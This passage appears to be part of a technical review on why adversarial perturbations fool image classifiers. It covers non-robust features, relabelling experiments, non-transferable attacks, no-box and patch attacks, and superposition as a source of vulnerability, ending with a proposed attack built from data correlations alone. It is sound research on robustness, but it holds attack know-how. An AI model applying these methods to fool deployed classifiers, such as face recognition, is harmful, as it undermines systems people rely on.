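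For a linear feature, the loss of usefulness has a simple formula. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considered a pattern a of length 1, where f(x) measures how strongly the pattern is present in an image. Under an L2 budget ε,

usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the images along a. The correlation can't exceed 1, so any pattern with σ below ε is non-robust. As in the linear theory, the weak directions are those in which the data vary little.

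Goh split photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10 into uncorrelated patterns, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The fine patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. To get one that was, he added up all the patterns below a certain robustness, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label. This method uses only statistics of the data, so an attacker could copy it, but Goh didn't test whether moving images along the combined pattern fools a neural network.

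### Training on images with the wrong labels

A network computes far more complicated features than these, and nobody can list them all. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested indirectly whether gradient-based perturbations contain patterns that predict labels in real data:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class t, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to a particular other class.
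3. Use the classifier's gradient to make a small change to the image, so that the classifier assigns it to class t.
4. Label the changed image as t, although a person would still see the original class.
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The L2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. An image has 3,072 values, and spreading this budget evenly over them allows a change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255 to each. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

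| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations must have included patterns that also occur in real images of class t. If they had been meaningless noise that happened to fool one network, the new classifier would have learned to detect that noise, which ordinary photographs don't contain, and would have scored about 10%.

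The fixed rule is the harder test. If it assigns dogs to the class "horse", every perturbed dog is labelled as a horse, and a classifier that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs horses. To classify real dogs correctly, it has to rely on other patterns, even though the visible ones point to the wrong class.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random labels on five sets of medical images. The new classifiers scored well above chance on all five. For example, they reached 59% on a tissue dataset, where chance is 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%.

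These experiments support the idea that attackers exploit real correlations in the data. They don't show that an attacker could find those correlations without training a model, because a trained network's gradient produced every perturbation. The attacker could train a surrogate on the same data, and the results help explain why perturbations made with the surrogate also fool the target classifier. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. Perturbations from the original network most often fooled the kinds that learned the most from those images.

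As with linear models, a surrogate may be less helpful if the attacker's data come from a different source than the target's. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical classifiers on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar defects. On the tissue images, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while the accuracy of one trained to resist perturbations fell from 76% to 46%. They attribute the larger drop to non-robust features. If image defects disturb these patterns so easily, a surrogate trained on another hospital's scans might learn patterns that the target doesn't rely on.

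### Visible features in the perturbations

With random labels, some of the accuracy comes from features that people can see. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images, using only ten patterns that small perturbations can't reverse. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10, the dataset he used, was 63.3%, so visible features could account for a larger share of the accuracy than he suggests.

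*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), from the same team, explains how this can happen. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the perturbation then moves every image 0.1 towards its new label. A new classifier can learn from this weak but consistent signal. Under the fixed rule, the visible feature still points strongly to the original class, so a shift of 0.1 can't help the classifier predict the new label. Goh's classifier got only 6.8% under the fixed rule, below chance, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. The medical experiments used only random labels, so they are open to this objection.

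Eric Wallace, who led the earlier work on trigger words, suggested that the new classifier was copying the old one. He showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from another network's mistakes, even without perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such copying supports their case. If a moderately accurate network labels green images as frogs, a new network can learn that green suggests a frog, but this helps on real photographs only if frogs tend to appear against green. They also noted that the effect occurs between different network designs, so the new network can't just be recovering the old one's weights.

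### Perturbations that carry no such patterns

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, concludes from this kind of evidence that the directions used to attack a network are the ones it uses to classify. This isn't true of every attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed perturbations that fool one network f while leaving ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, correct. The ten had the same design but different random starting weights. His attack minimizes

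L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the other networks predicting the correct class y. The attack therefore avoids patterns that all the networks have learned from the data. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as the new label.

| Perturbation | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Accuracy after retraining, correct labels | Accuracy after retraining, next class |
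|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the target, but they rarely transfer, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful from them. It learns the visible content instead, so it usually predicts the next class. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this, with accuracies of 11.3% using random labels and 7.8% using the fixed rule, both close to chance.

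Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial perturbations come from useful features, and that fixing bugs in the model therefore won't remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the relationship they had found, because the perturbations that don't transfer are also the ones a classifier can't learn from. They added that their own classifiers trained under the fixed rule relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD agree with this under the L2 budget but not under the L∞ budget, so which patterns a classifier relies on more depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

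Ordinary attacks produce both kinds of perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful perturbation changed the answers of four other networks with the same design. They compared that change with the usual difference in answers between real images of the two classes. If the change was less than a tenth of that difference, the perturbation was probably exploiting a flaw in one network. On CIFAR-10, 64% of successful perturbations fell below this threshold at ε = 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A data-only attacker can't find flaws that exist only in one network's weights, so an attacker with the gradient probably has the biggest advantage when the budget is very small.

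Nakkiran gives an extreme example of such a flaw. He trained a network to distinguish black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Brightness separates the classes so well that a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. An attacker who studied the squares would conclude that only an obvious change in brightness could work. But the network had memorized the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost all test images. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it could memorize the wrong labels.

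### Training methods that ignore the patterns

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a different objection. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, extracted from classifiers trained on labels. They then trained networks on each version without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, or removing added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by that of a linear classifier fitted after the same training on ordinary images.

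The worst value of this ratio across all the training methods was 0.79 for robust features but only 0.31 for non-robust ones. The original experiments, which trained on labels, had found similar scores of 0.85 and 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to one training method and not "real" features. Perturbations transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

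This is a reasonable objection to calling the patterns meaningful, but it doesn't show that their correlation with the labels is false. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. Engstrom and colleagues had already written in 2019 that a dataset can contain such features without every model learning them. The main implication for an attacker is that a surrogate should be trained in the same way as the target.

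Li and colleagues also questioned whether changing the data alone can make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produced a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues found much less robustness with a stronger attack, and took this as evidence that the model is also a source of weakness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a classifier was 42% accurate against perturbations of 3/255, compared with 4% for an ordinary one, but its accuracy fell to 2% at 8/255. Their alternative explanation is that non-robust features probably reappeared during training, since most successful attacks at 8/255 also affected the other networks. Visible shapes are made up of smaller patterns, and a network can learn those instead of the shape.

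### Image attacks without the target's gradient

Copying fine detail from one image into another, which an attacker might try in order to avoid training a model, rarely transferred the wrong label in experiments by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Natural Jammers*). They used ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network misclassified but a network trained to resist perturbations got right. With the fine detail removed, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these photographs correctly, which suggests that the detail had been misleading it. When they combined the detail from each photograph with the coarse content of another, the network gave the combined image the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Putting the detail back into its own photograph restored the wrong label in 99.9% of cases.

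Zhang and colleagues conclude that such detail misleads a network only when it is aligned with the shapes in the image it came from. But their test was harsh. In most of the photographs, removing the detail didn't correct the network's answer, so the detail may not have caused the mistake. They also copied detail from only one photograph at a time. An attacker would do better to look for patterns that many images of a class share, which is roughly what a network does during training.

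An attack can also disrupt image classifiers without any knowledge of labels. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) describes an attack that suppresses an image's fine detail and adds noisy detail. It uses no model, queries or dataset, yet it had an average success rate of 98.13% against ten ImageNet classifiers. A data-only attack on photographs would therefore need to be compared with this kind of noise, just as the attacks on text needed to be compared with random words.

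*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that PGD mostly changed fine detail when attacking ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers but coarser patterns when attacking ImageNet ones, so fine detail isn't always the best place to look for patterns to exploit.

Most attacks described as "no-box", meaning without access to the target, use a surrogate to find the patterns:

- *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* used only ten face images to train a surrogate and make each altered image. This reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity recognition system from 100% to 15.4%.
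- *MF-CLIP* (2023) assumes that the attacker doesn't even have the target's training data. Its surrogate is CLIP, a general model trained on a huge collection of images and captions.
- Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, use more information about the data. Their perturbed images are meant to match the distribution of real images from the target class, because the boundaries between classes differ from one model to another. Class averages have a similar purpose, but this method learns how to produce the perturbations.

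### Associations with visible objects

Some associations that fool image classifiers are easy to see once someone points them out. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for such associations in a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They took an image generator, a network that draws pictures from internal numbers, and changed those numbers instead of individual pixels until it drew a patch that made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The patch had to work on many photographs and in random positions, which favours patterns that don't depend on one image. They call this method a *feature-level attack*.

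The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the classifier might mistake a bee for a fly when colourful round objects were present. To test this, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence that the picture showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly. The test matters because a generated patch could fool the classifier through a hidden pattern, whereas the traffic light was an ordinary photograph that a person chose after seeing the circles in the patches.

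The pasted-object results show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. For most of the associations, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures. They then pasted the chosen object into 50 images and reported the six in which confidence in the wrong class rose most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

None of these associations came from dataset statistics alone. Casper and colleagues made the patches using the classifier's gradient, and they also made some that transferred from a group of other models. A simple version that used only data did badly. When they shrank random photographs of the target class and used them as patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, not much above the 0.001 expected if confidence were spread evenly over 1,000 classes. For the ten best of 100 generated patches, printed and photographed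 beside everyday objects, the average was 0.31.

A more careful attacker could count which objects often appear with each class in labelled photographs. Casper and colleagues didn't test this, and it probably wouldn't have identified the traffic light, since few photographs of flies are likely to contain one. The effect also depends on the rest of the picture. The patches that made the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies looked different from those that made it mistake bees for flies, so a list of objects associated with flies would omit part of what the classifier had learned.

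## How correlations between inputs determine which perturbations fool a network

The traffic light that made a classifier mistake a bee for a fly has no obvious connection with flies. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest why unrelated inputs can matter so much to a classifier. They mostly study networks small enough that the best perturbation has a simple formula, and they find that correlations in the training data can largely determine that perturbation.

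### Features that share directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of m numbers, which is a point in m-dimensional space. Many features seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the more strongly an input has a feature, the further its point lies in that feature's direction. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers.

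When directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1, then

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢᵀvⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is called *interference*. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one input. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that every contribution pushes the reading the same way. The 900 weak features in the earlier Gaussian model also added up like this, but each of them predicted the label, whereas the features an attacker changes to create interference may be unrelated to it.

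*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this as a cause of adversarial examples. In its small networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

### The best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to sort inputs into k classes. Each input contains one or more numbers between 0 and 1 as evidence for each class, and many of these numbers are zero. The correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore compute the true label exactly after any perturbation, which is not possible for photographs.

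The network squeezes the input x into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and then computes a score for each class:

h = Wₑx, z = W_d h

Let vᵢ be the direction in which input i moves h (a column of Wₑ), and let w_c be the direction along which the network reads the score for class c (a row of W_d). To turn source class s into target class t, an attacker has to raise z_t − z_s. A perturbation r changes this difference by (w_t − w_s)ᵀWₑr. Under an L2 budget, the change is largest when r points the same way as Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), so

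rᵢ ∝ vᵢᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the target and source class directions. In the trained networks, evidence for a class moved h in roughly the same direction that the network used to compute that class's score from h, so the overlaps between class directions are enough to predict the attack.

If all the class directions were at right angles to each other, the formula would change only the evidence for the source and target classes. The attack could then succeed only by giving the target more evidence than the source, which changes the true label. Stevinson and colleagues tested networks with as many dimensions as classes, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the true label.

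### Seven classes on a circle

Suppose a network has seven classes and two dimensions, with one input per class, and spaces the class directions evenly around a circle in the order 0 to 6. Neighbouring classes are then about 51° apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so the best perturbation from class 0 to class 1 is

r_c ∝ cos(2π(c − 1)/7) − cos(2πc/7)

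| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to its input | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.85 |

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 6, which are neither the source nor the target. Subtracting the direction of class 0 from that of class 1 gives a vector at about 116° around the circle. Class 2 is at 103°, almost in line with this vector, while class 1 is at 51°. Raising the evidence for class 2 therefore helps class 1 overtake class 0 more than raising the evidence for class 1 does.

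For instance, the inputs might be 0.8 for class 0, 0.5 for class 1 and 0.1 for each of the other classes. Adding the changes in the table, multiplied by 0.043, is just enough to make the network choose class 1. No input changes by more than 0.04, and class 0 still has far more evidence, with 0.78 against 0.52. If the attacker changed only the evidence for classes 0 and 1, the network would switch when both reached 0.65, exactly where the true label changes. In this example, the attack therefore works entirely because it also changes the inputs for the other classes, which should be irrelevant.

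The formula covers one pair of classes at a time. If the target were class 3, the attack might have to pass through the regions for classes 1 and 2. Stevinson and colleagues note that the boundaries with these intermediate classes can then also shape the perturbation.

### How well the prediction matches PGD

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions it was zero.

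This agreement is partly expected, because in a linear network Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows the gradient of a loss computed from those scores. PGD would find a similar direction even if the class directions didn't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

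The cosines for the larger networks were still 0.96 and 0.92 when Stevinson and colleagues added a non-linear step to the output. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs had cosines of 0.86 and 0.79.

Varying the number of classes per dimension gives better evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability. The table shows the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack with ε = 0.2.

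| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't be the whole explanation. The network kept 87.2% accuracy with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, but only 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions.

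In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Correlated inputs and transfer

The formula depends only on overlaps, so rotating or reflecting all the directions together does not change the attack. Two networks with completely different weights can have the same best perturbations if their classes are arranged in the same way.

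If the arrangements differ, the attack can fail completely. Suppose a second network also spaces seven classes around a circle, but in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The best perturbation from class 0 to class 1 in the first network then has a cosine of zero with the best one in the second, so it doesn't change the second network's preference between the two classes.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the training data make separately trained networks choose the same arrangement. They used three kinds of data:

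- *Uncorrelated*: each input is active or zero independently of the others.
- *Paired*: each input for one class is active whenever a partner input for another class is.
- *Global*: classes with neighbouring numbers tend to be active together, and the last class counts as a neighbour of the first.

For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and compared all 45 pairs. The similarity scores below are correlations between the two networks' tables of class overlaps, so 1 means the same arrangement. Transfer is the share of attacks made on one network that also fooled the other.

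| Training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

When the data are uncorrelated, the classes are interchangeable, so their order around the circle can differ from one network to the next. When classes are correlated in pairs, the two classes in each pair end up at right angles, but the pairs' positions relative to each other are not fixed. Global correlations link every class to every other and fix their order around the circle.

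The large jump from 5% to 98% fits the explanation well. But changing the correlations also changes the inputs being attacked. If neighbouring classes are often active together, more inputs may have nearly equal evidence for two classes, and almost any perturbation could fool a network on those inputs. Applying random perturbations of the same size to all three kinds of data would show how much this matters. The similarity scores also suggest that pairing would improve transfer less in larger networks, where it barely made the arrangements more alike.

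### From correlations to an arrangement

Correlations between features determine how a network arranges them. Stevinson and colleagues propose that networks keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* found a more detailed pattern. Its networks put correlated features at right angles if there was room, side by side if there wasn't, and merged them into one when space was very short. Features that never occur together pointed in opposite directions.

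*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes how interference between correlated features can be useful. The researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of words from Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so some overlap between the directions representing them helps the network recover "Christmas" when "December" is present. The months formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the word counts vary most.

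For a linear network that reconstructs its input, the data determine the overlaps exactly. The best network with m dimensions keeps the m largest principal components, and the overlap between two features is an entry in the matrix that projects the data onto those components. An attacker could calculate this overlap without seeing any weights.

Non-linear networks don't always follow this rule. Prieto and colleagues trained some on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would, but with six to ten dimensions they used pairs of opposite directions. On the text data, a penalty on large weights (weight decay) made networks follow the correlations more closely. So an attacker needs to know something about the network's size and training as well as the data.

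A wrong guess about the arrangement could make an attack fail. In the circle example with global correlations, placing correlated classes side by side gives the order 0 to 6. Keeping them as close as possible to right angles would suggest the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, in which consecutive numbers such as 0 and 1 are 103° apart. An attack designed for one of these arrangements has no effect on the other.

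### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues also looked for signs of interference in vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier. They trained 12-layer models on CIFAR-10 and inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful PGD attack, they measured how much the perturbation pushed the image towards each of the ten classes. They then compared this profile with the one predicted from overlaps between class directions. They left out the source and target classes because their values are bound to agree.

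| Dimensions | Correlation with predicted profile | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car to the model also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. It also fell in ResNet-50 models, from 0.80 to 0.33, while their accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 94%, so the trend doesn't depend on the loss of accuracy in the narrow transformers.

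Some of the fall would occur anyway, because with a two-dimensional bottleneck a perturbation can change the ten scores only through two numbers. A random shift that favours the target over the source has an average cosine of about 0.64 with the predicted direction in two dimensions, but only about 0.26 in ten. This effect probably doesn't fully explain the high correlations measured for the narrower bottlenecks.

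The last column matters more for the cause of vulnerability. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, although the average overlap fell by four-fifths. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise as the bottleneck widened, from 50% to 77%, and Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the narrow models aren't vulnerable merely because they have less capacity. But removing most of the interference between classes didn't protect the model, so the attack presumably used other weaknesses, perhaps including interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

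Strong weight decay can make a model behave as if it had a narrow bottleneck. When the researchers increased weight decay in models with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted profile rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Models trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged the classes in similar ways, with cats near dogs, for example. Each image has only one label, so these arrangements can't come from classes appearing together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangements reflect which classes the network tends to confuse. When they fine-tuned a model already trained on 14 million other images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. An attacker who relied on cats being near dogs would therefore do worse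 against a model that rarely confuses them.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the training data, from 10% to 100% of the time. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other on ordinary inputs, so a network can store more of them. Vulnerability to the attack from *Toy Models of Superposition* had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of features stored per dimension.

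The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. This may be because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so the attacker has fewer contributions to add up. The result supports the idea that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

Changing how often features are active also changes the data, so Gorton and Lewis also ran the reverse experiment, training networks on the same data with adversarial perturbations included. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined in detail, the average interference was about half as large.

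Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that such networks drop the features that perturbations can easily disrupt. In one experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training against perturbations made the network discard exactly the 70 weak ones, even when an ordinary network kept all 100. The experiment favored this outcome because the strong features were 30 times as large, so an error of the same proportion in a weak feature added only a 900th as much to the network's loss. Still, the result resembles the earlier one for linear classifiers, where this kind of training removed weak features that were present in the data.

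The evidence from full-sized networks is more mixed, because nobody can count their features directly. Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition in these models to test whether this affected robustness.

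In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features, and found that training against perturbations could raise or lower it. The number rose by up to 100% in tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Both papers' results depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover a network's real features, but this one makes it hard to argue that robust networks always have less superposition.

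### An attack from correlations alone

Stevinson and colleagues computed every predicted attack from the network's weights. Their results show that the training data can determine the best perturbation, but they didn't build a perturbation from the correlations and test it on an unseen network. The 98% transfer rate also comes from attacks on a trained surrogate network.

Their global data would be a good place to try. The probability that an input for class c is active is p + A·cos(φ + 2πc/k), where φ is drawn at random for each example. The covariance between the activity of two different classes b and c is therefore

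(A²/2) · cos(2π(b − c)/k)

These covariances are proportional to the overlaps between directions on the circle. If the network places correlated classes side by side, an attacker could change each input in proportion to its covariance with the target's input minus its covariance with the source's input. For seven classes and an attack from 0 to 1, the inputs for classes 2 to 6 then change in the same proportions as before: 0.85, 0.68, 0, −0.68 and −0.85. For classes 0 and 1, the attacker would have to replace each input's own variance with the value from the cosine formula.

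Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) set a partial precedent in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* by calculating perturbations from the training images, their labels and the network's architecture, without using trained weights. They used a theory of extremely wide networks trained in very small steps, which gives an explicit formula for the trained network's output. The perturbations fooled real two-layer networks that were wide enough for the theory to apply. The formula is in effect a surrogate that the attacker solves instead of training, and it is less accurate for networks trained in the usual way.

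To test whether correlations alone are enough to design the perturbations, researchers would have to fix the perturbation budget and the rule for turning correlations into an arrangement before accessing the target network. The attacker would estimate the correlations from a separate sample. The researchers would then apply each perturbation once to networks trained from many random starts, checking that the true label stays the same. They would also need to vary the bottleneck, since the same correlations can lead to different arrangements.

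The most important comparison would be with an attack based on the class-mean difference. In the global data, inputs labelled 1 tend to have more evidence for class 2 than inputs labelled 0 do, so this simpler attack would already raise that evidence. The covariance attack would have to beat both it and random perturbations to show that the arrangement adds anything useful. Perturbations from a surrogate would show how much room there is for improvement. On uncorrelated data, the covariance attack should almost always fail because the data don't favour any arrangement.
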